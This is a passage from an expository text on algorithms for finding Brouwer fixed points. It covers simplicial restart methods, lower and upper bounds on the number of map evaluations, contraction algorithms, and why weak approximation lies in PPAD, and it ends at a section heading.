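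The new method can start at any grid point v. Each label i has a direction, the step that moves one unit from coordinate i to the next coordinate, or to coordinate 0 if i = d. If v has label i, the method steps from v in direction i until a new label j appears. One must appear because each step lowers coordinate i, and label i cannot occur where that coordinate is 0. The method then searches the triangles in the wedge that directions i and j span from v. Each new label adds a direction and a dimension. If the walk reaches the edge of the wedge through a door, it drops a direction and continues in the lower dimension. It ends when it has found all d + 1 labels. The method does not cycle, again because each simplex on the path has at most two neighbours and v has only one.

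A restart of the worked example shows the saving. Of the three vertices of the final cell for N = 4, (1, 1, 2) has the smallest residual, 0.05. On the grid with N = 8 the same point is (2, 2, 4), in eighths, and it has the label 0. The method moves to

(2, 2, 4) + (−1, 1, 0) = (1, 3, 4),

which has the label 1. The direction for this label leads to

(1, 3, 4) + (0, −1, 1) = (1, 2, 5),

which has the label 2, and the search is over. It needed three labels, one of which was already known. Kuhn's first algorithm reaches the same cell from the boundary after 13 evaluations. The residual at the centre of this cell is about 0.046.

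*A New Constructive Proof to the Existence of an Integer Zero Point* also uses this method, under the name (n + 1)-ray algorithm, to prove that certain maps equal 0 at a point with integer coordinates.

### Vector labels on a grid

The later methods can also use vector labels, which make the answer more accurate. Let G be the map that agrees with F at the grid points and is linear on each cell. Van der Laan proves that a cell is completely labelled, in the vector sense, exactly when it contains a fixed point x* of G. The weights from the linear equations give the position of x*.

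The value G(x*) is a weighted average of the values of F at the vertices of the cell. If F has Lipschitz constant L and the cell has diameter δ, each of these values is within Lδ of F(x*). Since G(x*) = x*, it follows that

|F(x*) − x*| ≤ Lδ.

For ordinary labels the bound is d(L + 1)δ. With d = 9 and L = 3, this is 36δ, compared with 3δ for vector labels. In the worked example F is linear, so G = F, and vector labels would give the fixed point c exactly, even on the coarse grid.

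For a general map, the bound still controls only the residual. But near a fixed point of a smooth map, one can combine the walk with Newton's method, which uses derivatives. Talman reports that an occasional Newton step speeds up convergence considerably.

### Published comparisons

Van der Laan compares two of the restart methods on a small labelled triangle with N = 4, starting from the point (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The sandwich method evaluates the map at 7 points and also visits 7 artificial points. The variable-dimension method needs 6 evaluations and no artificial points. The example is too small to show much about how the methods compare on larger problems.

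His larger tests use three models of exchange economies from Scarf's work, with 5, 8 and 10 goods. They compare two subdivisions for the variable-dimension method with vector labels, Kuhn's and one that van der Laan and Talman designed with cells as round as possible. The shape of the cells affects how many of them a path of a given length has to cross. Saigal had already found that two subdivisions of the cube with the same number of cells can perform very differently in high dimensions.

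All runs start from equal prices. The table gives the total number of evaluations over all grids and the largest final gap between demand and supply for any good, as a fraction of that good's supply.

| Goods | Evaluations, Kuhn's cells | Final gap | Evaluations, rounder cells | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 10⁻⁹ | 50 | 3 · 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 | 127 | below 10⁻¹³ | 121 | 8 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 205 | below 10⁻¹³ | 124 | below 10⁻¹³ |

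The rounder cells do better with 5 and 10 goods. With 8 goods they use six fewer evaluations but leave a larger gap, so that comparison is inconclusive.

The effect of the restarts is clearer. With 10 goods and Kuhn's cells, the gap is 0.59 after 10 evaluations, 0.04 after 65, 0.0003 after 110 and about 10⁻⁹ after 169. Van der Laan chooses each new grid according to how far the answer moved on the last one, so the grid is refined faster as the answers settle. The last grid has about 7 million steps a side. One pivot can raise a coordinate's largest value in the cell by at most one step. On that grid, a walk that had to raise the last price from 0 to 0.1 would take at least 700,000 pivots, compared with 205 evaluations for the whole series of restarts.

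## How many evaluations of the map are needed

Van der Laan's largest test took 205 evaluations, but a few tests can't limit the number that other maps may require. To find such limits, researchers treat the map as a black box and ask how many evaluations the best algorithm needs on the worst map. They count only the evaluations, not the computation between them. Most researchers work on the cube [0, 1]^d instead of the simplex.

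### One dimension

On the segment [0, 1], each step of bisection halves an interval that contains a fixed point. After n evaluations the interval has length 2^(−n), and its midpoint is within 2^(−(n+1)) of a fixed point. For ε = 10^(−6), 19 evaluations are enough. If the map has Lipschitz constant L, a weak ε-fixed point takes about log₂(L + 1) more evaluations, because the residual is at most L + 1 times the distance to the fixed point.

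For strong approximation, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Let g move each point of the segment a tiny distance δ towards a point c, or to c itself if c is closer than δ. An evaluation at a distance of δ or more from c shows only whether c is to the left or to the right. An opponent can choose c during the run and always answer that c is in the longer of the two parts still possible. After n evaluations, c can be almost anywhere in an interval of length at least 2^(−n), so the midpoint is the best answer.

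Bisection must evaluate the map at one point before choosing the next. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) considers algorithms that must submit their points in k batches. On a segment, these algorithms need on the order of (1/ε)^(1/k) evaluations to find a weak ε-fixed point. For ε = 10^(−6), that is about a million evaluations with one batch, a thousand with two and a hundred with three.

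### Strong approximation fails in the plane

In two dimensions, if the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1, no finite number of evaluations guarantees a strong approximation. The map g leads to a short proof. For a small number η > 0, let

h(x) = η · max(0, δ − |x − c|),

which is positive only in the strip of points closer than δ to the vertical line at c. Define two maps of the square:

F(x, y) = (g(x), y + h(x)(1 − y)),
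G(x, y) = (g(x), y − h(x)y).

F and G both move points horizontally towards the line. Inside the strip, F also moves them up a little and G moves them down a little, so F's only fixed point is (c, 1) and G's is (c, 0). Outside the strip, the two maps are identical. Both have Lipschitz constant 1 + η, because the second coordinate of the image changes by at most the change in y plus η times the change in x.

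Suppose an algorithm makes T evaluations. The opponent sets δ = 2^(−(T+1)) and answers as before, leaving y unchanged. After the last evaluation, some interval of length at least 2^(−T) still has no evaluated x inside it. If c is the midpoint of this interval, every evaluated point lies outside the strip, so all the answers fit both F and G. The fixed points of F and G are a distance 1 apart, so any point the algorithm returns is at least 1/2 away from one of them. The argument works for every T and every η > 0.

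The weak problem is trivial for the same maps. Neither map moves any point by more than δ, so every point of the square is a weak ε-fixed point for any ε above δ.

Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024), in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*, prove that strong approximation already fails when the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. They turn the strip by 45 degrees. When distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, it is enough to check that a map does not stretch distances along the two diagonal directions. One of these directions now runs along the strip and the other across it, so the two effects that add up to 1 + η above never combine. The result also covers randomized algorithms, because finding the right strip among N is like looking up an item in a sorted list of length N, which takes at least log₂ N − 1 comparisons on average even with random choices.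 Since N can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm with a bounded expected number of evaluations can guarantee a point within 1/4 of a fixed point.

### A hidden path

For weak approximation, finitely many evaluations are enough once a Lipschitz constant is known. Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (1989) that, in the worst case, every algorithm that relies on evaluations, including Scarf's and Kuhn's, needs a number of steps exponential in both the number of digits of accuracy and the number of variables. Scarf had conjectured that his method typically takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables. The theorem does not refute this, since it concerns only the worst case.

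The 1989 lower and upper bounds on the number of evaluations matched only for d = 2. *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (Chen and Deng, 2008) closed the gap for every fixed d.

The lower bound starts from a game on a grid with m points on each side. In two dimensions, the first player secretly draws a path that starts at a known point and runs left or right for some distance in each row before going up to the next. The second player names grid points. If a point is not on the path, the first player answers "no". If it is, the first player reveals the path from the start to one step beyond that point. The second player wins by naming the end of the path.

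The first player can hold out for a long time by drawing the path only when forced to:

- If the question is about a row that the path has not reached, the answer is "no", and the path will avoid that point.
- If the question is about the current row, the first player completes the path through this row. The path leaves by a column that no question has touched and climbs to the next row that no question has touched.

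Each question uses up at most one row, so the number of questions needed grows in proportion to m. In three dimensions the rows become layers, and the first player hides a two-dimensional path inside each layer. Tracing each path takes on the order of m questions, so all m layers take on the order of m². In d dimensions the same construction gives m^(d−1), and Chen and Deng prove that (m/256)^(d−1) questions are not enough.

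Such a path can be turned into a map that moves points back towards the start, except in a thin pipe around the path. Inside the pipe, the map moves points differently, so that its only fixed point is at the path's end. Evaluating the map at any point requires at most two questions about the path, so an algorithm that finds the fixed point with few evaluations would win the game with few questions.

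The size of m depends on how thin the pipe can be. The map must move points by more than ε everywhere except near the end, or the algorithm could stop early. The displacement F(x) − x must also change direction across the width of the pipe. If it has Lipschitz constant M, this change needs a width of about ε/M, so m can be of order M/ε.

### Bisection with a wall of points

Chen and Deng's algorithm extends bisection to higher dimensions. In a triangle, we can describe it with the doors from Sperner's lemma. The algorithm cuts a labelled region in two along a grid line and evaluates F at every grid point on the cut. If the boundary of the whole region has an odd number of doors, the boundary of exactly one part does too, because each door on the cut counts once for each part. That part contains a fully labelled cell, so the algorithm discards the other.

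For cubes, Chen and Deng define a similar kind of boundary face. Like Kuhn, they add an artificial outer layer that contains exactly one such face. On a square grid with n points a side, the cuts have lengths n, n/2, n/2, n/4 and so on, about 3n points in total. Choosing between two halves of a segment takes one evaluation, but in d dimensions each cut is a wall of up to n^(d−1) points, and the whole search takes at most 7n^(d−1) evaluations.

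Both the upper and the lower bound are of order (M/ε)^(d−1) for fixed d. Since M is at most L + 1, and L at most M + 1, one usually writes (L/ε)^(d−1). Checking a whole grid takes on the order of (L/ε)^d evaluations. For L/ε = 100 the comparison is:

| Dimension | Best possible, (L/ε)^(d−1) | Whole grid, (L/ε)^d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |

At a billion evaluations a second, the best algorithm in ten dimensions would take about 32 years, and evaluating the map at every grid point would take about 3,200. One more decimal digit of accuracy would multiply the best algorithm's time by a billion.

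These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the constants in the lower bound are very small. Chen and Deng prove the bound only for M/ε above 192d³, which is 1,536 for d = 2. For d = 10, their formula gives a positive number only when M/ε is at least 1,638,400. The theorem determines how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks, but it does not prove that a ten-dimensional problem with L/ε = 100 needs 10¹⁸ evaluations.

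Randomization does not change the exponent. According to Chen and Deng, *Paths Beyond Local Search* (Xi Chen and Shang-Hua Teng, 2007) proves a lower bound of order n^(d−1) for randomized algorithms on the grid. For quantum algorithms, Chen and Deng report a lower bound of order n^((d−1)/2) and an upper bound of order n^(d/2). With n = 100 and d = 10, these last two expressions equal 10⁹ and 10¹⁰.

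Choosing the points one after another also saves less than it does on a segment. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* gives the exponent of 1/ε as (d^(k+1) − d^k)/(d^k − 1) when the points are chosen in k batches. For one batch this is d, the same as for the whole grid. In the plane, the exponent is 2 for one batch, 4/3 for two and 8/7 for three, and it approaches 1 as k grows.

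### Contractions

If F is a contraction with factor β < 1, each application of F multiplies the residual by at most β. Plain iteration therefore finds a weak ε-fixed point after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − β) evaluations in any dimension, and the bound (L/ε)^(d−1) does not apply. The number of evaluations is still very large when β is close to 1.

For contractions in Euclidean distance, ellipsoid methods take a number of evaluations and a running time that are both polynomial in d, log(1/ε) and log(1/(1 − β)). These methods rely on the fact that, in Euclidean distance, each evaluation confines the fixed point to a ball.

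Many applications instead lead to contractions in the max norm, which measures distance by the largest coordinate difference. One example is simple stochastic games, in which two players move a token around a graph and chance decides some of the moves. In these games, 1 − β can be exponentially small in the size of the game. In 2003 Shellman and Sikorski found a max-norm algorithm that needs on the order of log^d(1/ε) evaluations, which is exponential in d. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found the first algorithm that needs only polynomially many evaluations, on the order of d² · log(1/ε).

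It excludes a large part of the cube with each evaluation. Let a be the evaluated point and x* the fixed point, and suppose that F does not lower coordinate i of a. Then x* cannot lie in the pyramid below a in direction i, which consists of the points x with aᵢ − xᵢ = |a − x|. If it did, we would have

F(a)ᵢ − x*ᵢ ≥ aᵢ − x*ᵢ = |a − x*|,

so F would not bring a and x* closer together, although it is a contraction. In the same way, if F does not raise coordinate i, the pyramid above a is excluded. In a square, the pyramids are the four triangles cut out by the two diagonal lines through a. If F moves the centre of the square up and to the right, x* is not in the left or the lower triangle, and half of the area is gone.

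Later evaluations must also exclude a large part of the remaining region. We can define a map that shifts each point p in every direction i in proportion to the difference between the remaining volumes in the two opposite pyramids at p. By Brouwer's theorem this map has a fixed point, where the two volumes are equal for every i. Evaluating F there excludes one pyramid of each pair, which is half of the remaining volume.

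Chen and colleagues work with grid points instead of volumes. They prove that, for some grid point and at least one direction, each of the two pyramids contains at least 1/(2d) of the remaining candidates. So about 2d² · ln n evaluations are enough on a grid with n steps per side. For d = 10 and ε = 10^(−6), their choice of n gives about 6,400 evaluations, regardless of β.

The factor β drops out because one can replace F by (1 − ε/2)F. The new map is a contraction with factor at most 1 − ε/2, and if it moves a point by at most ε/2, then F moves that point by at most ε. The method therefore also works for maps with Lipschitz constant exactly 1, so weak approximation takes polynomially many evaluations for these maps, even though strong approximation is impossible in the plane.

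The user does not have to be certain that F is a contraction. If any two evaluated points violate the condition, the algorithm can return them as proof that F is not a contraction. Chen and colleagues show that if no two do, some contraction has the same values as F at all the evaluated points, so the bound still holds.

### From few evaluations to less computing time

The 2024 method needs few evaluations but can still be slow, because it finds each balanced grid point by brute force, which can take time exponential in d. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) improve on this by observing that the map whose fixed points are balanced itself has Lipschitz constant 1, so Shellman and Sikorski's algorithm can find an approximately balanced point. The resulting algorithm uses on the order of d · log(1/ε) evaluations and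 runs in time (d · log(1/ε))^O(d), where O(d) stands for at most a constant times d.

The decomposition theorem splits the coordinates into two groups. An outer algorithm searches over the second group. Each time it needs a value, an inner algorithm holds those coordinates fixed and finds an almost fixed point in the first group. Each new inner answer must stay close to all earlier ones, because otherwise the outer algorithm would be working with a map that stretches distances. In the max norm these conditions describe boxes, and if every two of the boxes intersect, they all share a point.

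According to Chen and colleagues, Feodorov and Haslebacher used an earlier version of this theorem to reach a running time of (d · log(1/ε))^O(√d), the first subexponential in d. The square root comes from splitting the coordinates into about √d groups of √d each. Solving one group takes time exponential only in √d. Nesting the groups multiplies about √d evaluation counts, each polynomial, and the product is also exponential only in √d. The same result gives the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games.

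There are also results for distances measured in the ℓp norm, which adds up the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate differences and takes the p-th root. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and the max norm is the limit as p grows. *Monotone Contractions* (2024) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions in every ℓp norm with finite p when the dimension is fixed. Its own results concern contractions that are also monotone, meaning that raising coordinates of x never lowers a coordinate of F(x). For monotone contractions in three dimensions, on the order of log(1/ε) evaluations are enough, with polynomial time per step.

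### Maps with random noise

The hard maps used to prove the lower bounds are very specific, and a small disturbance might make them easier. Smoothed analysis tests this by adding random noise to an arbitrary map and averaging the running time over the noise. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to maps on the d-dimensional unit ball with Euclidean distance. If the Lipschitz constant and the amount of noise are fixed, the expected time to find a weak ε-fixed point is at most 2^O(d) · log(1/ε), compared with (1/ε)^O(d) in the worst case without noise.

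The algorithm covers the domain with small balls and evaluates F at the centre of each. A ball of radius r can contain a fixed point only if the residual at its centre is at most (L + 1)r. The algorithm discards the balls that fail this test, covers the rest with balls of half the radius, and repeats. At radius r there are about (C/r)^d balls for some constant C. The noise spreads out the possible values of F, so the chance that any one ball passes the test is proportional to r^d. The powers of r cancel, so the expected number of surviving balls is about the same at each of the roughly log₂(1/ε) scales.

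Attias and colleagues derive from a construction by Rubinstein that the number of evaluations is still at least exponential in the dimension d, even with noise and for a fixed ε. Adding noise on purpose does not avoid the worst case either. The noise must be no larger than about ε to keep the answer valid, and the spread of values is then so small that the bound returns to (1/ε)^O(d).

They also analyse a homotopy method that follows a smooth path and uses derivatives of F. With probability at least 1 − p, it finishes in time 2^O(d) · poly(1/p)/ε. Its dependence on ε is worse than that of the covering method, but earlier work gave no explicit time bound for such methods on general smooth maps.

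### When the algorithm can read the formula

None of these lower bounds applies to an algorithm that can read the map's formula. In the strip example, c is a constant in the formula for F, so such an algorithm can write down the fixed point (c, 1) without evaluating F. If F(x) = Ax + b for a known matrix A and vector b, it can find a fixed point by solving linear equations, whatever the Lipschitz constant.

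The bounds cannot rule out a fast general method for explicit maps. If P equals NP, such a method exists for maps that are computable in polynomial time and have a known Lipschitz constant, because weak fixed points are easy to check. The black-box bound (L/ε)^(d−1) would still hold, so evidence that explicit maps are hard must come from something other than counting evaluations.

Max-norm contractions need only polynomially many evaluations when the map is a black box. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed points of explicit contractions may be computable in polynomial time because, as far as they know, every fixed-point problem proved to be among the hardest in its complexity class needs exponentially many black-box evaluations. A polynomial-time algorithm for explicit contractions would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, which has been an open problem for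 decades.

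## Why weak approximation belongs to PPAD

When an algorithm can read the map's formula, researchers study how hard weak approximation is by comparing it with other search problems, because counting evaluations cannot show this. The comparison uses a complexity class called PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". Papadimitriou (1994) defined the class in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument* for problems that have an answer because a path with one known end must have another, which is also why Kuhn's walk succeeds.

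### The End-of-Line problem

PPAD is defined through a search problem called End-of-Line. An instance describes a huge directed graph, which is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. The nodes are all strings of n bits, and two Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, determine the arrows. For each string, the circuit S computes a successor or "none", and the circuit P computes a predecessor or "none". An arrow leads from v to w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v.

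Every node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The string 00…0 has an arrow out and none in, so it is one end of a path. The task is to find any other end of any path.

Here is an instance with n = 3, with the eight strings written as the numbers 0 to 7:

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
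| Successor | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | none | none |
| Predecessor | none | 4 | none | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The arrows form the path 0 → 5 → 3 → 6, the path 2 → 7 and a cycle between 1 and 4. Since 0 is the known end, the correct answers are 6, 2 and 7. The nodes 2 and 7 count even though no path leads to them from 0.

An answer always exists. Like Kuhn's walk, the path from 00…0 cannot return to an earlier node, so it must stop somewhere else.

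In a graph with eight nodes, one can find a solution by inspection. But when n = 100, two circuits of a few thousand gates can describe a graph with about 10³⁰ nodes. In *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Goldberg (2011) considers the two obvious methods, checking every string in turn and following the path from 00…0. Both take exponential time in the worst case.

The problem would be much harder if it asked for the other end of the path that starts at 00…0. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* calls this end the path-following solution. Papadimitriou proves that finding it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof uses Bennett's result that a machine can carry out any such computation reversibly, so that each of its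 states has at most one successor and one predecessor. If the states are the nodes of the graph, the path from the initial state ends at the state that contains the result.

### Between P and NP

A search problem A reduces to a search problem B if one polynomial-time function turns each instance of A into an instance of B, and another turns any answer to that instance of B into an answer to the original instance of A. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line.

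PPAD contains every total search problem solvable in polynomial time, because the second function can solve the original instance itself and ignore the answer to End-of-Line. PPAD lies inside TFNP, the class of total search problems whose answers have polynomial length and take polynomial time to check. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that End-of-Line belongs to TFNP because every instance has an answer, and evaluating S and P a few times is enough to check one. If P equals NP, every problem in TFNP, and therefore every problem in PPAD, has a polynomial-time algorithm.

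For well-behaved maps, weak approximation is in TFNP because Brouwer's theorem guarantees an answer and one evaluation of F checks it. Papadimitriou defined smaller classes because TFNP probably has no complete problem, a problem in the class to which all the others reduce. No algorithm can decide whether a given search problem always has an answer, so there is no known way to list the problems in TFNP. The form of an End-of-Line instance guarantees an answer, and End-of-Line is complete for PPAD by definition.

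### The two conditions

Part 2 of Proposition 2 in Etessami and Yannakakis states that weak approximation is in PPAD for every family of maps that is polynomially continuous and polynomially computable.

Polynomial continuity, defined in the section "Almost fixed points and points near a fixed point", ensures that a grid step 1/N with polynomially many bits is small enough. N can be exponentially large. A grid point X₀ and a permutation π specify each cell in Kuhn's subdivision. When d = 10 and N = 10³⁰, for example, the grid point has 11 coordinates of about 100 bits each and the permutation needs about 40 more bits, so roughly 1,140 bits can represent any one of the 10³⁰⁰ cells.

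A family of maps F is polynomially computable if it meets two requirements. First, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute linear inequalities that describe the domain of each map. Second, for every rational point x in the domain, F(x) is rational and can be computed in time polynomial in the combined length of x and the instance.

Neither condition implies the other:

- The map on [0, 1] that squares x n times in a row has Lipschitz constant 2ⁿ, which takes only n + 1 bits to write. The family is polynomially continuous. But the image of 1/2 is 2^(−2ⁿ), which takes about 2ⁿ bits, so the family is not polynomially computable.
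- Let K = 2^(2ⁿ), and let F(x) be the smaller of 1 and Kx. If x is positive and has at most 2ⁿ bits, then x is at least 1/K and F(x) = 1, so there is nothing to calculate. If x has more bits than that, the algorithm has enough time to multiply by K. The family is polynomially computable, but F climbs from 0 to 1 within a distance of 1/K, so it is not polynomially continuous.

A problem in PPAD must also have answers that a computer can write down and check. For this purpose, *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026), which studies firms that sell in several markets, sets a polynomial bound on the length of rational outputs. In weak approximation, the grid points provide such answers.

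If the domain is a polytope other than the unit simplex, Etessami and Yannakakis first replace F by a map G on the unit simplex that has the same fixed points after rescaling. An almost fixed point y of G may lie outside the region that corresponds to the polytope, but G(y) always lies inside it. If G moves y by a small enough distance, then by continuity it also moves G(y) very little, so rescaling G(y) gives an almost fixed point of F. The scaling factor and the tolerance needed for G both have polynomially many bits.

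### Cells as nodes

The proof turns Kuhn's subdivision of the simplex into an End-of-Line instance. The nodes are the cells whose vertices together carry at least the labels 0 to d − 1. Two nodes are neighbours if their cells share a door, a face with exactly those labels. Etessami and Yannakakis add Kuhn's artificial layer on every side of the simplex instead of only one, but the extended simplex still has a single outer door.

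Given a string, an algorithm can decode X₀ and π, compute the d + 1 vertices and find their labels by evaluating F. If the string does not represent a cell with the required labels, it becomes an isolated node. Otherwise the replacement formula gives the neighbours. These steps take polynomial time, so polynomial-size circuits can also perform them.

As in Kuhn's walk, a fully labelled cell has one door and every other node has two, but one of the starting cell's doors leads outside. The ends of the paths are therefore exactly the starting cell and the fully labelled cells, and any vertex of a fully labelled cell solves the weak problem.

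The graph usually contains more than the path that Kuhn's algorithm follows. In the section "Labelled subdivisions and Sperner's lemma", the map with η = 0.001 had 299 fully labelled cells on a grid with 300 steps a side. Together with the starting cell, they are the 300 ends of 150 paths. Kuhn's first algorithm passes through only five cells and stops within 1/150 of the fixed point (1/2, 1/2, 0). An algorithm for End-of-Line may instead return the fully labelled cell at the corner (0, 0, 1), which also solves the weak problem but is almost as far from the fixed point as possible.

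Papadimitriou had already placed Sperner's problem in PPAD for each fixed dimension. He worked with a cube because he knew of no simple standard subdivision of a tetrahedron, and he left out the details above three dimensions. In Etessami and Yannakakis's proof, the dimension is part of the instance and can grow with it.

### Why a record of the entry door is not enough

The edges of the graph still lack directions. Scarf's and Kuhn's algorithms do not need them, because they keep track of the newest vertex and so never leave a cell through the door they used to enter it. The circuit S receives only a cell and must compute from that cell alone which of its two neighbours comes next.

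Etessami and Yannakakis explain why adding a bit to each node to record the door of entry fails. Each cell then appears twice, once for each direction of travel, and so does each path. In the worked example of Kuhn's algorithm, the nine cells become eighteen nodes. One path leads from the starting cell to the fully labelled cell, and the other leads back, ending at a new copy of the starting cell.

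This copy is an end of a path other than the known end, so it is a correct answer to the End-of-Line instance. But anyone can write it down without evaluating F, and it gives no information about almost fixed points. The direction must therefore depend on the cell alone.

### A direction computed from the cell

In a triangle, left and right are enough to give each path a direction. We draw the triangle with corner 0 at the bottom left, corner 1 at the bottom right and corner 2 at the top, and cross every door with the label 0 on the left and the label 1 on the right. The outer door lies below the triangle, so crossing it this way leads up into the starting cell. If a cell has two doors, they share a vertex, and a path that enters through one door and leaves through the other keeps this vertex on the same side. One door therefore leads in and the other leads out. Goldberg uses this rule, and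 Papadimitriou uses its mirror image.

For higher dimensions, Etessami and Yannakakis compare two permutations. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps puts it in increasing order, and odd otherwise. The vertices of a cell form a loop, in which each step u_j moves one unit to coordinate j from the coordinate before it (for u₀, from coordinate d). Let w be the vertex opposite the door, and go once around the loop from w:

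- σ lists the labels of the door's vertices in the order in which they appear.
- τ lists the numbers of the steps, from the step out of w to the step back into w.

The arrow through the door leads out of the cell if the two permutations have opposite parity, and into the cell if they have the same parity.

For the first two cells of the worked example, with coordinates in quarters, the rule gives:

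| Cell | Door | w | σ | τ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 2, −1), (2, 3, −1) | (2, 2, 0) | 0, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 2 (even) | in |
| First | (2, 3, −1), (2, 2, 0) | (3, 2, −1) | 1, 0 (odd) | 1, 2, 0 (even) | out |
| Second | (2, 3, −1), (2, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 1, 0 (odd) | 0, 2, 1 (odd) | in |
| Second | (1, 3, 0), (2, 3, −1) | (2, 2, 0) | 0, 1 (even) | 1, 0, 2 (odd) | out |

The first row is the outer door. It has no cell on its other side, so the starting cell has one arrow out and none in, as End-of-Line requires. The second and third rows describe the same door from its two sides, and both give an arrow from the first cell to the second. Kuhn's walk follows these arrows.

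Two facts make the rule work in general. The first is that it gives the arrow between two neighbouring cells the same direction from either cell. The door's vertices have the same order in both cells, so σ stays the same. The replacement formula swaps the steps into and out of w, which are the first and last entries of τ. In the table, 1, 2, 0 becomes 0, 2, 1. A single swap changes whether τ is even or odd, so an arrow that leads out of one cell leads into the other.

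The second fact is that a cell with two doors has one arrow in and one out. Suppose that w has the same label as the k-th vertex of the door. For the other door, the trip around the loop starts at that vertex, so the first k entries of τ move to the end. Moving one entry past the other d takes d swaps of neighbours, which makes kd swaps. In σ, the repeated label moves to the front, which takes k − 1 swaps. Then the first k of the d labels move to the end, which takes k(d − 1). The total is

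kd + (k − 1) + k(d − 1) = 2kd − 1.

This number is always odd, so exactly one of the two permutations changes between even and odd, and the two doors get opposite directions.

The graph is now a valid End-of-Line instance, which proves the proposition. For a family that is polynomially computable and polynomially contracting, strong approximation reduces to weak approximation and is therefore also in PPAD.

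The directions also strengthen Sperner's lemma. Every path has one end with an arrow out and one with an arrow in. Since the starting cell has an arrow out, the fully labelled cells with an arrow in outnumber those with an arrow out by one. For the map with η = 0.001, there are 150 of the first kind, all pointing up in the drawing, and 149 of the second, all pointing down. *Oriented Euler Complexes and Signed Perfect Matchings* (von Stengel and Végh, 2012) proves in a general setting that the two ends of a pivoting path have opposite signs. The theorem also covers Lemke and Howson's algorithm for two-player games.

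### Without directions: the class PPA

Without the orientation rule, the proof would only place weak approximation in PPA, a class that Papadimitriou introduced in the same paper. In a PPA problem, the graph is undirected and every node has at most two neighbours. One end of a path is known, and the task is again to find another. PPA contains PPAD because one can ignore the directions of the edges. Papadimitriou left open whether the two classes are equal.

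One of Papadimitriou's examples of a problem in PPA is about Hamilton cycles, which are closed routes that visit every node of a graph exactly once. If three edges meet at every node, a theorem by Smith implies that a graph with one Hamilton cycle has another. To find it, one deletes an edge from the known cycle and changes the resulting route one edge at a time until its ends can be joined to form another Hamilton cycle. The intermediate routes form a path in a much larger graph, but someone who starts in the middle of that path cannot tell which direction leads away from the known cycle.

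The shape of the space can determine whether a geometric problem has consistent directions. According to *Consensus Halving is PPA-Complete* (2017), finding a fully labelled cell in a three-dimensional cube is in PPAD. Grigni showed that the same task is PPA-complete in a space made from a Möbius strip and a line segment. On a Möbius strip, left and right swap after one trip around, so no rule based on them can be consistent.

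Tucker's lemma shows how easy it is to take the directions of the edges for granted. It is a relative of Sperner's lemma with labels ±1, ±2, …, ±d. If opposite points on the boundary of a cube have opposite labels, then two neighbouring points somewhere have opposite labels. Papadimitriou's paper states that the search problem is in PPAD and refers to other work for the directions. De Loera and colleagues point out that there is no natural way to direct the edges, and that the problem is not known to be in PPAD. *Computing Exact Solutions of Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (2019) reports that even the two-dimensional problem is complete for PPA, so if it were in PPAD, PPA and PPAD would be equal.

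### NP-hardness and long paths

Weak approximation is very unlikely to be NP-hard, because every instance has an answer that is easy to check. Goldberg explains Megiddo's argument for this using the satisfiability problem. This NP-complete problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true.

Suppose that satisfiability reduces to weak approximation. The reduction turns each formula into a map and a tolerance, and every weak fixed point of that map into the correct answer for the formula. Take an unsatisfiable formula. Its map has a weak fixed point y of polynomial length. Given y, anyone can construct the map, check that y is a weak fixed point and confirm that the reduction turns y into the answer "no". So y is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

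Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of this kind, which would imply NP = coNP. Here coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has a short proof that is easy to check. Goldberg writes that complexity theorists consider NP = coNP almost as unlikely as P = NP. The argument uses only membership in TFNP, so it applies to every problem in PPAD.

Membership in PPAD does not give a polynomial-time algorithm. Each step along the path takes polynomial time, but the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the instance. In the worked example, the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to N. A grid with N = 10³⁰ steps a side would take more than 10³⁰ pivots, or over 30 trillion years at a billion pivots a second, even though N can be written in 100 bits.

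A long path does not prove that a problem is hard, either. In that example, the fixed point c appears in the map's formula. Yannakakis makes the same point about linear programming. The simplex method takes exponentially many steps under many pivoting rules, but other kinds of methods solve linear programs in polynomial time. An algorithm for End-of-Line could likewise find an end without following any path.

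## Evidence that weak approximation is hard

Weak approximation is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A polynomial-time reduction turns any End-of-Line instance into a map and a tolerance ε, and any weak ε-fixed point of the map can be converted back into an end of a path. A polynomial-time algorithm for weak approximation would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm cannot exist, so the evidence against it is the evidence that End-of-Line is hard.

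### Turning a path into a map

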